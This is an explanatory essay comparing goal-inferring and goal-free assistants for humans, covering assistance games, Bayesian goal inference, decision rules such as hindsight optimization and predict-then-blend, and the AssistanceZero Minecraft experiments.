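# Goal inference versus goal-free assistance: what comparisons would justify preferring one

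## Helping someone whose goal is not known

An artificial assistant is a robot or program that acts alongside a person to make their task easier, such as a robot arm that helps someone eat or a program that completes a programmer's lines of code. It usually has to start helping before it knows what the person wants. An assistant that uses goal inference estimates the goal from what the person does or says, then acts on that estimate. In goal-free assistance, the assistant doesn't estimate the goal and looks for actions that should help whatever the goal turns out to be, for instance by increasing what the person is able to do.

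*AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the choice with a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person who wants to go through C. One robot tries to infer this goal, wrongly settles on B and opens that door. Another robot doesn't guess the goal and instead tries to raise the person's empowerment, a measure of how many different future situations the person's own actions can bring about. It opens both B and C because the person could then reach more places. It leaves A shut because that door is too small for the person, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

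The robot that makes no guess is the better helper in this scene because the scene assumes that the inferring robot guesses wrong. If the inferring robot had picked C, the person would have got through just as well. A robot that thought B and C about equally likely could also have opened both doors for that reason, without using empowerment. How strongly the example supports goal-free assistance therefore depends on how often an inferring robot guesses wrong and what it does when it is unsure.

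### States, actions and rewards

Both approaches use the vocabulary of sequential decision problems. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including which doors are open and where the person stands. An action is something an agent can do in a state, such as opening a door or waiting. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of an agent choosing each available action. When the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP).

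A reward function gives each state or action a number for how good the person considers it. The simplest one gives 1 when the person gets through door C and 0 otherwise. A richer one could represent that the person prefers C, would accept B and hates waiting. In this literature, "goal" can mean either a single target state or a whole reward function.

Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third.

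### The assistance game

An assistance game is a decision problem in which two players share a reward function that only one of them knows. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines it with a human H and an assistant R, who act in one environment with a set of states $S$ and have action sets $A^H$ and $A^R$. A parameter θ, from a set Θ of possible reward parameters, encodes what the human wants. The first state and θ come from a distribution $p(s_1, \theta)$. At each step both players act, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and both actions, and both players receive the same reward, $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$.

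What separates the players is the information that their policies can use. The human policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ depends on the state and on θ. The assistant's policy $\pi_R(a^R \mid h_t)$ depends on the history $h_t$, meaning all the states and actions up to now, and θ does not appear in it. The score of the pair is the expected discounted sum of their shared reward:

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

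The assistant needs the history because the present state can leave out evidence about the person's goal. A person standing midway between B and C may have come from either side, and someone who has just walked past B probably does not want B. An assistant that infers goals uses such evidence to compute probabilities over Θ, normally with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief after an observation.

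θ can be one of four doors, or something far larger. For a coding task, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, it could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass. In their own experiments, which take place in the building game Minecraft, it is a complete target house, and they put the number of possible goals above 10<sup>400</sup>.

The definition does not require the assistant to estimate θ. Any rule that maps a history to an action is a valid policy and can be scored by J, even if it ignores goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses the notation of the assistance game for such an assistant, whose objective is the influence of the human's actions on future states. Goal inference and goal-free assistance can therefore be compared by their scores in the same game.

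### Where the formulation comes from

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) modelled assistance as a decision problem in which the person's goal is hidden. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) developed this into the hidden-goal MDP. The person has one goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find, and keeps it throughout. The person and the assistant take turns, and the assistant sees everything except the goal. Fern and Tadepalli noted that the assistant can ask, work towards the most likely goals, or take actions that help with many possible goals. They had therefore already included broad help of the door-opening kind as one way an assistant might use its beliefs about the goal.

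The hidden-goal MDP treats the person as part of the environment, with a fixed policy. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made the person a player. They saw two faults in inverse reinforcement learning as a recipe for assistance. The method infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee could learn to seek coffee for itself rather than for the person. Sharing the person's reward fixes this. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently teaches the task poorly, because efficient behaviour may never show the robot where the spare beans are.

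In an example from their paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.51, so the person barely prefers paperclips, and the robot starts out treating every θ as equally likely.

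If the person acts as though alone, she makes two paperclips, because they earn 1.02 and one of each earns only 1. The robot concludes that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 45.9 to her, but 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each, if the robot reads this as a sign that she is nearly indifferent. A person who knows that an assistant is watching therefore has a reason to act differently than she would alone, and an assistant that models her as acting alone will misread her.

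The robot's mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is. A robot that had seen nothing would choose it, since 90 of one item would be worth only 45 on average. So an assistant can reason entirely in terms of possible goals and still choose an action that looks goal-free.

The name "assistance game" later replaced the longer one, and researchers have varied the details. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the person moves first in each round and the robot sees the move before it responds. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) represents θ as a statement of intent in ordinary language and penalizes the assistant for using the user's time, including time spent reading its questions.

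### Two bodies or one machine

Experiments on assistance fall into two settings. In a shared workspace, the person and the assistant are separate bodies in one environment, like the person and the robot with the doors. In shared autonomy, the person steers a machine and the assistant adds to the steering or changes it. Du and colleagues tried their method in both. Their shared-workspace assistant moves heavy blocks that trap a simulated person on a grid, and their shared-autonomy assistant helps a real player land a spacecraft in a video game.

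Terms differ between papers. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) uses "shared autonomy" for both the one-machine case, which it calls shared-control teleoperation, and the two-body case, which it calls human-robot teaming. In its teleoperation example, a person uses a joystick to guide a robot arm towards a bite of food. In its teaming example, a person wraps boxes while a robot stamps others.

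In a shared workspace, the assistant changes the surroundings but leaves the person's own movements alone, whereas in shared autonomy it can alter the movements themselves. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes the usual mechanism as arbitration, which combines the user's control signal with the assistant's. The user's signal may also be poor. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, a 2025 review, covers machines that people steer by brain signals, where the software has roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds to extract an intention from a noisy recording. In such systems, the evidence about the goal can be weakest where the assistant has the most power to override the person. Good results in tasks with doors and blocks therefore don't show that a method can be trusted to alter a person's movements.

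### What a claim of "better" has to name

Du and colleagues drew a conditional verdict from their experiments. They found goal inference preferable when the candidate set, the list of goals that the assistant considers possible, is small and correct. When the set is large or leaves out the true goal, they found that empowerment can raise the person's success rate considerably, though the person then takes longer to arrive. That is a claim about a comparison, and any such claim has the same parts. Let F be a goal-free assistant, I a goal-inferring one, and m the measure of success, with higher values better. F is preferable to I on a given range of tasks, for a given population of people, if

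$$\mathbb{E}[m(F)] > \mathbb{E}[m(I)]$$

where both averages run over those tasks and those people. The question is for which tasks, people, measures and versions of I the inequality holds, and what evidence would show it.

The choice of measure can change which method comes out ahead. Suppose that F always gets the person to the goal at step 5, while I gets them there at step 2 but fails one time in five. F has the higher success rate (100% to 80%). With discounted reward, I scores higher at γ = 0.9 (0.72 to 0.66), but F scores higher at γ = 0.99 (0.96 to 0.79). None of these measures accounts for whether the person did anything. Du and colleagues describe someone in a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person to the end, and both would count as reaching the goal. The 2025 review warns that more aggressive help may raise task success while reducing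 the user's agency, and *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* questions the common assumption that people want more help whenever it improves performance.

The population matters too, and it may include people nobody set out to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) notes that earlier goal-free work either paired one assistant with one simulated user or assumed that the user and bystanders were adversaries. It shows that an assistant can reduce a bystander's influence over what happens by helping its user.

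Goal-inference methods vary in strength, so beating a weak one does not show that a goal-free method is better than goal inference in general. One common weak design helps only once it is confident of a single goal. In the feeding experiment of Javdani and colleagues, an assistant of this kind was active for only 31% of the time on average. They built another assistant that also keeps probabilities over goals but moves the fork towards all the bites while it is still unsure.

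Experimenters also compare an assistant with baselines other than the rival method. A baseline is any method run on the same task for comparison, and the simplest is to have no assistant. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, a simulated human builder completed about 72% of the target house with help from an assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm. The same builder alone completed about 71%, using about as many actions. Without this comparison, readers could not have known that the assistant contributed almost nothing.

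An oracle is an assistant that is told the true goal, so its result is the best attainable. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in the journal version of their paper, compared goal-inferring assistants with a random baseline and an oracle in another study with doors. Twelve computer science graduate students crossed a grid of cells to fetch an object, and had to open a door to leave each cell. An assistant could open one door ahead of them. Two versions of a goal-inferring assistant cut the number of actions by 55% and 51%. An assistant that opened a door at random would have cut it by 25%, and an oracle by 78%. The inferring assistants therefore closed about half the gap between the random assistant and the oracle. The rules also favored goal inference, because only one door could be open at a time, which left little room for an assistant that helps by keeping several ways open.

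People are slow and get tired, so many experiments simulate the human with a program. Fern and colleagues built theirs from the recorded actions of their twelve students. They used it to test assistants that plan further ahead, and savings rose from 54% to as much as 62%. They cautioned that the planning assistant drew its predictions from the same program that simulated the person, so its model of the human was exactly right. No assistant has that advantage with a real user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* avoids this problem by giving the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulator.

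## How an assistant infers a goal and acts on it

An assistant that infers goals forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each goal the person might have, and then uses a decision rule to choose an action based on that belief. Two assistants with the same belief can act differently if their decision rules differ, so an assistant can do harm even when its belief is reasonable.

Reports of failure often don't separate errors in inferring the goal from errors in acting on it. Du and colleagues write that their goal-inferring assistant failed when it was "mistaken or uncertain" about the goal and moved a block on top of it. Better inference would help when the assistant is mistaken. But an uncertain assistant may believe exactly what the evidence supports and still err by covering a square that the person may want, so it needs a better decision rule.

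### From actions to a belief

The assistant starts with a candidate set and a probability $b(g)$ for each goal $g$ in it. When the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, the assistant multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that goal would have done the same. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule:

$$b'(g) = \frac{b(g)\,P(a \mid s, g)}{\sum_{g'} b(g')\,P(a \mid s, g')}$$

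Suppose a person on a grid may be heading for A, B or C, and the assistant gives each goal a probability of 1/3. She takes a step that someone heading for A or B would take with probability 0.6, and someone heading for C with probability 0.2. The assistant's probabilities become 0.43 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.14 for C. If she takes another step of the same kind, they become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05. The assistant is now almost sure that she isn't heading for C, but it still can't tell A from B, because her steps were equally likely under both goals.

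Rescaling can hide the fact that none of the candidate goals explains the step well. If the three likelihoods had been 0.06, 0.06 and 0.02, the beliefs would have come out the same. This might happen when the person wants something that is missing from the assistant's candidate set. The assistant can catch the problem only if it also checks the total before rescaling, which falls from 0.47 to 0.047.

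The likelihoods come from a model of how people act, and most researchers use noisy rationality. In this model a person usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones, and bad mistakes are rarer than small ones. Let $Q_g(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward that a person with goal $g$ can expect if she takes action $a$ now and acts well afterwards. The probability of each action is then

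$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q_g(s,a'))}$$

The number β sets how reliable the person is. Suppose she can step left or right, and the correct step is worth 1 more than the wrong one. At β = 0 she chooses at random. At β = 1 she steps correctly 73% of the time, and at β = 5, 99.3%.

β also sets how much the assistant reads into each step. If left leads to A and right leads to B, and the two start out equally likely, a single step to the left raises the probability of A to 73% at β = 1 and to 99.3% at β = 5. Now suppose that she wanted B and her hand slipped. An assistant that overrates her reliability becomes almost certain of the wrong goal after one slip. A step to the right would cancel the error, but by then the assistant may have done something that it cannot undo.

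*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applies this model to people steering a robot arm with joysticks. It uses costs instead of rewards, and the probability of a sequence of inputs falls exponentially with its total cost. The formula has no β, because multiplying all the costs by a constant has the same effect as changing β.

Javdani and colleagues also dealt with a problem that arises only when the assistant is already helping. Some earlier methods inferred the goal from the arm's starting and current positions and ignored the user's inputs in between. If the robot moves the arm towards a cup because the cup has been inferred as a likely goal, such a method counts that movement as further evidence for the cup. The cup's estimated probability then rises without any new information from the user. Javdani and colleagues prevented this by computing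 the probabilities from the user's inputs alone.

Their model still assumes that people steer as they would without help, but some participants in their experiment did not. One let the robot perform most of the task and corrected it only when needed. Steering without help would have required pushing the joystick along all three axes, but this participant never pushed it along one of them because the robot always moved that way unprompted.

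Noisy rationality also treats departures from the best action as random, so a consistent habit looks like a preference. Rohin Shah, then a research scientist at DeepMind, said on TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast, that a robot using this model to interpret government spending might conclude that Western countries care only a little whether people elsewhere have food. Shah thought this was in some sense an accurate reading of their actions, though perhaps not what anyone would want the robot to learn.

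### From a list of goals to a reward function

A list of possible goals works well when the goals are doors or objects on a table, but less well for trade-offs, such as how much speed a person would give up for safety. Inverse reinforcement learning handles trade-offs by estimating a reward function from behavior. Suppose a walker receives a penalty of 1 for each step and an extra penalty of $w$ for each step beside a cliff. She can take a path of four steps, two of them beside the cliff, or a detour of seven steps away from it. If she takes the detour and is fully rational, then $4 + 2w$ must be more than 7, so $w$ is above 1.5. An observer can't tell from her choice whether $w$ is 2 or 20.

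Bayes' rule works here as it does for a list of goals, except that it assigns a probability to each value of $w$ rather than to each goal. Many methods instead return the single reward function that makes the observed behavior most probable. Both approaches require heavy computation, because calculating how likely the behavior is under a reward function requires the $Q$ values for that function, and finding them means solving a planning problem. A simple search repeats this for every reward function it tries.

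IQ-Learn, which Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2021, avoids the repeated planning by searching for $Q$ directly. It relies on the fact that, under noisy rationality, $Q$ determines both how the person acts and what the reward must be. With β = 1, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

and the reward follows by subtraction:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

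where $s'$ is the next state. If an action has a $Q$ of 5, the next state has a value of 5 and γ is 0.9, the action itself earns 0.5, and the other 4.5 is the discounted value of what comes afterwards. The program adjusts $Q$ so that the implied reward is high on the steps that the person took. It also holds down the value of the starting states, since otherwise it could simply assign a high reward to everything.

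Inverse Q-learning has worked on problems where the reward is hard to write down. The team Obsidian used it to come second in MineRL BASALT, a competition that Shah discussed on TalkRL. Entrants had to train agents for Minecraft tasks such as making a waterfall and taking a picture of it, and the organizers supplied no reward function. Those agents worked alone, so the result doesn't show how well a recovered reward would guide an assistant.

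IQ-Learn returns one reward function, with no probabilities for the alternatives. Since many reward functions can produce the same behavior, an assistant that maximizes this one acts on a single guess. Shah pointed out that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't require choosing one reward function. A method can keep a distribution over reward functions, but many versions based on deep learning drop it.

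An assistant can also infer a goal from the present state of the world, without a record of actions. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah and other researchers treated the state of a room as the outcome of what people had done in it. A robot that finds unbroken vases on a table can infer that somebody wanted them whole, because vases break easily and are hard to repair. The robot has to know this about vases beforehand. It gets no such evidence from a room where things stay in place by themselves.

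### Acting on the most probable goal

Under the simplest decision rule, the assistant picks the most probable goal and helps with it as though it were certain. Designers like this rule because it works with any planner that can handle a single known goal.

The example of the person who may want A, B or C shows where it goes wrong. Suppose the assistant can move a block in one of two ways. The shortcut move buries B but saves her a step if she wants A. The safe move leaves every goal reachable. Let $L$ be the loss from a failure, measured in steps. The table gives the loss from each move, compared with the best move for that goal.

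| Move | Goal is A (0.43) | Goal is B (0.43) | Goal is C (0.14) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0 | $L$ | 0 | $0.43L$ |
| Safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

An assistant that has settled on A looks only at the column for A and takes the shortcut, even though it believes, correctly given what it has seen, that B is equally likely. It would do the same if a failure were as bad as a thousand steps.

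The usual safeguard is to wait until the assistant is confident about the user's goal, as one of the assistants in the feeding experiment did. Javdani and colleagues call this approach predict-then-blend. The system predicts one goal and gives its own commands more weight, relative to the user's, as its confidence rises. In the version they tested, confidence was $1 - d/D$, where $d$ was the distance from the robot's hand to the nearest target and $D$ was a threshold beyond which confidence was zero. With a threshold of 50 cm, a hand 20 cm away would give a confidence of 0.6.

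An assistant that waits avoids acting boldly on a wrong guess early on, but it also withholds help that would suit every goal, such as moving the hand forward when all the objects on a table are ahead of it.

Some newer systems learn how much weight to give the assistant. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains a neural network that receives every goal's probability and position, along with the user's input. It can therefore distinguish a belief of 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14 from one of 0.43, 0.29 and 0.28, which have the same top probability. The network outputs one number between 0 and 1, the share of control given to the assistant. It can learn to reduce assistance when two goals are almost equally likely, but it does not choose a movement that serves both.

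### Weighing every goal by its probability

Instead of picking a goal, the assistant can work out how good an action would be for each goal and average the results, using its beliefs as weights. If $Q^R_g(s,a)$ is the value of the assistant's action $a$ when the goal is $g$, it chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_g b(g)\,Q^R_g(s,a)$$

In the block example, this means comparing an expected loss of $0.43L$ for the shortcut with 0.43 for the safe move. The assistant makes the safe move whenever a failure counts for more than one step. More generally, the shortcut is better only if A is more than $L$ times as likely as B. If a failure counts for 100 steps, A has to be over 100 times as likely. Suppose the person then takes steps that are three times as probable under A as under B. The odds are 81 to 1 after four steps and 243 to 1 after five, so the assistant would take the shortcut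 only after the fifth. By then, the shortcut might no longer save her anything.

An even more cautious assistant can judge each action by its worst result across the candidate goals, an option Shah also mentioned. It would then make the safe move for any $L$ above 1, however likely A was, as long as B remained a candidate. This rule uses the list of goals but ignores their probabilities.

Javdani and colleagues used the probability-weighted rule, under the name hindsight optimization, to control their robot arm. To calculate the value for each goal, they assumed that the user would stop steering and the robot would finish the task. This assumption made the calculation fast and kept errors in the user model from affecting the values, though those errors could still distort the robot's belief about the goal. They also penalized the robot for departing from the user's command, so that it wouldn't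 override the user for a small gain.

"Hindsight" refers to the assumption that the assistant will learn the goal right after its next action, which is why the average uses the best plan for each goal. Javdani and colleagues show in their longer 2017 paper that the real cost of finishing the task can therefore be higher than the estimate but never lower. A planner that Kris Hauser published in 2013 assumes instead that the assistant will learn nothing more. It looks for the single plan with the lowest average cost under that assumption, then plans again when new inputs arrive. Its estimate is too high, since an assistant can usually adjust as it learns. The true cost of the best possible assistance lies between the two estimates.

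The 2015 experiment with the robot arm is a useful test of decision rules because both systems predicted the user's goal in the same way. Ten people with robotics experience used the arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with hindsight optimization, which acts on all of the robot's beliefs about the goal, and once with predict-then-blend. They finished faster (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021) with hindsight optimization.

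On average, participants leaned toward predict-then-blend, giving a rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer predict-then-blend) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization). With so few people this was not statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what Javdani and colleagues had expected. People felt less in control with hindsight optimization, and one complained that the system seemed to have "a mind of its own". Those who preferred predict-then-blend often pushed against the robot.

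For one such participant, the researchers calculated what the robot would have done if it had known the goal, and found that the participant's inputs would sometimes have opposed those actions too. Neither the robot's belief about the goal nor its decision rule can explain this. The robot probably had the wrong idea of how the person wanted to reach the object, since it modeled the person as caring only about distance to the target. Replacing the assistant's belief with the true goal in this way shows whether better inference could have fixed a problem.

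### Planning for what the assistant will learn

An assistant can also take account of how its actions will change what it knows. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see part of the state. Here the hidden part is the goal. The best value that an assistant can reach from state $s$ with belief $b$ is

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a\;\mathbb{E}\left[R_g(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s', b')\right]$$

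where $b'$ is the belief after it has seen what the person does next. Asking a question may earn nothing in itself and still be the best action, because it leads to a better $b'$. Hindsight optimization replaces $b'$ with certainty, so it sees no benefit in asking.

Shah illustrated the advantage of full planning with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, wait for Alice to get home, ask which filling she wants and add it.

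Hindsight optimization would also start with the crust, which is useful for every pie, but it would handle the filling differently. Suppose Alice is home but won't mention the filling unless the robot asks. Using invented numbers, let the penalty be 10 for a wrong filling, 1 for a question, because it interrupts her, and 0.5 for a minute's wait. If the robot guesses, its expected penalty is about 6.7. Hindsight optimization assumes that the answer will arrive by the next step regardless, so it scores a question at 1 and a wait at 0.5. The robot waits, faces the same choice a minute later and waits again. A robot that plans for what it will learn would ask, because waiting brings no information.

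Javdani and colleagues knew that their method never seeks information. They argued that it doesn't need to in teleoperation, because the user steers constantly and so supplies evidence without being asked, and that frequent questions would annoy people. Their argument is sound for a joystick but weaker for a task in which the person may be absent or silent for long periods.

### When inference and action are separate stages

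*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Shah, Freire and colleagues, compares two designs. In reward learning, one module estimates what the person wants and another acts on that estimate. In assistance, a single agent does both and treats learning about the goal as a way to get a good outcome. Shah explained on TalkRL that the reward-learning module can pass on a full distribution over possible goals, and the acting module can then maximize expected reward. Separating the modules therefore doesn't force the system to commit to one goal, but the acting module can't plan to learn more about what the person wants.

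Shah named three benefits of joining them. The robot can make plans that depend on answers it doesn't have yet, as with the pie. It can ask only the questions that matter for what it is about to do. And it can learn from what people do while it is helping them.

Shah described a household robot whose only job for now is to learn its owner's preferences. It sensibly asks when she likes to have dinner, but it also asks what color she would paint her house and where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All of these questions concern her reward function, and nothing in the learning module indicates which answers the robot will use.

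The block example shows how an assistant could calculate the value of asking a question. If a failure is worse than one extra step, asking whether the person wants C has no value, because the safe move is at least as good as the shortcut whatever she answers. Asking whether she wants A saves 0.43 of a step on average, because there is a 0.43 probability that she says yes and the assistant can take the shortcut. If answering would take her longer than that, the assistant should make the safe move without asking.

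Learning while helping is the benefit that depends least on full planning. In Shah's example, a robot loading the dishwasher sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie and fetches the mixing bowl. A reward-learning system that watches one whole session and helps only in the next would miss that chance. But the robot arm in the 2015 experiment updated its belief with every joystick input and acted on it at once, without planning to gather information. An assistant can therefore learn while helping just by repeating the inference often, though it needs full planning to decide when a question is worth asking.

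Assistance is equivalent to reward learning in one case, when all communication happens before the robot takes any other action and nothing more can be learned afterwards. Shah also stressed that the analysis concerns agents that are optimal for the mathematical problem and doesn't address how to build them.

Such an assistant is difficult to build because finding the best one for a person whose way of acting is fixed means solving a POMDP, and no efficient general method exists for this. Javdani and colleagues cite a result by Fern and Tadepalli for a simple case in which the assistant only suggests actions and the user accepts or rejects them. Choosing the best suggestions in this case is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists don't expect any fast algorithm to solve it. Fern and Tadepalli also found that a simple greedy policy has bounded regret, meaning there is a limit to how far it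 can fall behind the best policy.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar pair of results for a person and an assistant who both learn over many rounds of interaction. The person sees the state of the world, while the assistant sees only what the person does. The paper gives efficient algorithms that, over enough rounds, bring the pair to at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best joint policies would have obtained. It also proves that, under the usual assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every case, though particular tasks may be much easier than the worst case.

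In practice, designers use approximations, and it can help to separate prediction from action during training even when the finished assistant uses both. Laidlaw and colleagues believe that the standard learning algorithm failed in their Minecraft game because it had to learn to predict the goal and act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy signal. Much of the reward depended on what the simulated human did, and even a sensible guess about the house sometimes lost points. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing or breaking blocks tended to be a mistake, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict rewards and human actions, and a planner then uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

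## Whether goal inference breaks down when there are many possible goals

Supporters of goal-free assistance argue that goal inference scales poorly. Du and colleagues write that inferring a person's goal is hard when there are many possible goals or when the candidates are hard to specify. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds that intentions are difficult to infer in high-dimensional settings, where a situation takes many numbers to describe, and that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead an assistant to do serious harm.

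The argument combines three claims: computation grows with the number of candidate goals, an assistant has to watch a person for longer to tell more goals apart, and when people could want many different things, the assistant is more likely to leave out the true goal or misread how the person pursues it. These are separate problems, and solving one can make another worse. For example, a longer list of candidate goals is less likely to omit the true one, but it takes more computation.

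### The cost of computing a belief

An assistant that infers the goal from a list has to update a probability and solve a planning problem for each goal. This is easy for a hundred goals and impossible for 10<sup>400</sup>. A computer that handled a billion goals per second would need 10<sup>391</sup> seconds to update every goal once, and the universe is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old.

An assistant can avoid listing every possible goal if goals consist of parts. In the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues designed, the building area has 11 × 10 × 10 = 1,100 positions, and each can hold one of ten block types, including air. Their assistant stores a probability for each type at each position, which takes 11,000 numbers instead of 10<sup>400</sup>.

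The reward splits into parts in the same way. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 if it brings the building closer to the target house and −1 if it takes it further away. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to wood at some empty position. Placing wood there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, whatever the rest of the house looks like. To maximize immediate reward, the assistant should place a block whenever the probability that it belongs there is above 0.5, without ever comparing whole houses.

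Separate probabilities lose some information. If a roof will be either all brick or all wood, the assistant can give each block a 50% chance of being brick, but it can't record that the blocks will match. It makes up for much of this by recomputing the probabilities from the whole history of the game. Once the person lays one brick, the assistant can raise the probability of brick across the entire roof. Other goals may be harder to split up, such as writing a computer program, which may be worthless until every part works.

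### How much behavior the assistant has to see

Suppose that $N$ goals start out equally likely, and that each step the person takes is three times as probable under her true goal as under any other. After $k$ steps, the odds on the true goal against all the others together are $3^k$ to $N - 1$. To be 90% sure of the goal, the assistant needs $3^k$ to be at least $9(N-1)$. That takes 2 steps with 2 goals, 7 with 100, 11 with 10,000 and 15 with a million. Making the list of goals a hundred times longer therefore adds only about four steps.

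With 10<sup>400</sup> goals, the same formula gives 841 steps. A simulated human building alone in the Minecraft game places or breaks only about 200 blocks, so an assistant that waited until it had identified the house would not start before the human finished.

Real goals are rarely equally likely, which makes goal inference easier than the formula implies, but similar goals can make it harder. If a person walks down a long corridor towards one of two neighboring rooms, her steps are equally probable under both goals until she reaches the end, so even two goals can stay ambiguous for a long time.

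An assistant that can't tell which of two goals a person has can still help if both call for the same action, such as clearing the corridor. If they call for different actions, as when moving a block saves a step towards A but buries B, the assistant needs to see more of the person's behavior. The number of possible goals is a poor guide to how often this happens.

Du and colleagues tested goal inference on a grid, with two candidate goals and with every square as a candidate. When the simulated person started walled in at the center, the assistant succeeded 100% of the time with two candidates that included the true goal, and 50% of the time with the long list. The long list also contained the true goal and was short enough to compute with. Once the assistant had put a block on the goal, the simulated person just waited beside it, so the assistant learned nothing more. A better decision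 rule might have succeeded more often with the same list.

### A building game with more than 10<sup>400</sup> goals

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, often on small grids. Laidlaw and colleagues designed their Minecraft game to test whether an assistant could handle far more. A person and an assistant build a house together, and only the person can see the design. The designs come from a dataset of houses that people built however they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank the larger houses to fit and set some houses aside to test the assistant on designs it had never seen. The game has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment.

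AssistanceZero is an extension of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go better than any human. AlphaZero plans by simulating future moves, which requires knowing the state and reward that follow each move. An assistant doesn't know either, because the reward depends on a target house it can't see and the next state depends on the person. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network to predict, from the history of the game, the block at each position of the target house and the person's next action. The network also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the remaining reward.

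Before acting, the assistant runs many simulations from the current situation. At each simulated step it picks an action for itself, favoring actions that have scored well, that the network suggests or that it has rarely tried. It then draws an action for the person from the network's predictions. The reward for this pair of actions is an average over the predicted designs:

$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\,\hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

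Here $h'$ is the history after the simulated actions, so the prediction includes what the person's simulated action would reveal about the design. Hindsight optimization leaves this out. Each simulation ends at the first situation that no earlier simulation has reached, where the network's estimate replaces simulating the rest of the game. After each batch of games, training brings the network's suggestions closer to the search's choices, and its predictions closer to the real designs and the person's real actions.

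Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard learning algorithm that had contributed almost nothing. Each assistant played 1,000 games with a simulated human that imitates recorded players. The last column of the table shows how much of the house the assistant built.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Assistant's share |
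|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO had no memory of earlier steps. It was rewarded only for its own actions and got an extra training signal for placing the right blocks. AssistanceZero still built almost four times as much. It did equally well when the researchers switched off its search after training, so its advantage doesn't come from doing more computation during the game.

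In a smaller test, a version of AssistanceZero without memory built nothing useful on balance (−0.6%, compared with 25.2% for the full version). The full version evidently relied on information it gathered over time. But the test doesn't isolate the contribution of goal inference, because an assistant without memory can still learn something about the design from a half-built house.

AssistanceZero could handle so many goals because houses follow patterns. If the designs had been random arrangements of blocks, the blocks already in place would have given no clue about the next one, and a guess at one of the ten types would have been right a tenth of the time and lost 0.8 on average. In real houses, walls continue and roofs repeat a pattern. The assistant learned to finish a roof that the person had started. When it had built walls too tall and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it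 inferred the right height and broke the rest of them.

Mistakes are also easy to fix in this game, since one action removes a misplaced block. And some kinds of help require little knowledge of the goal. The assistant can dig out a foundation as soon as the person has outlined it, but it needs to know much more to add the final decorations.

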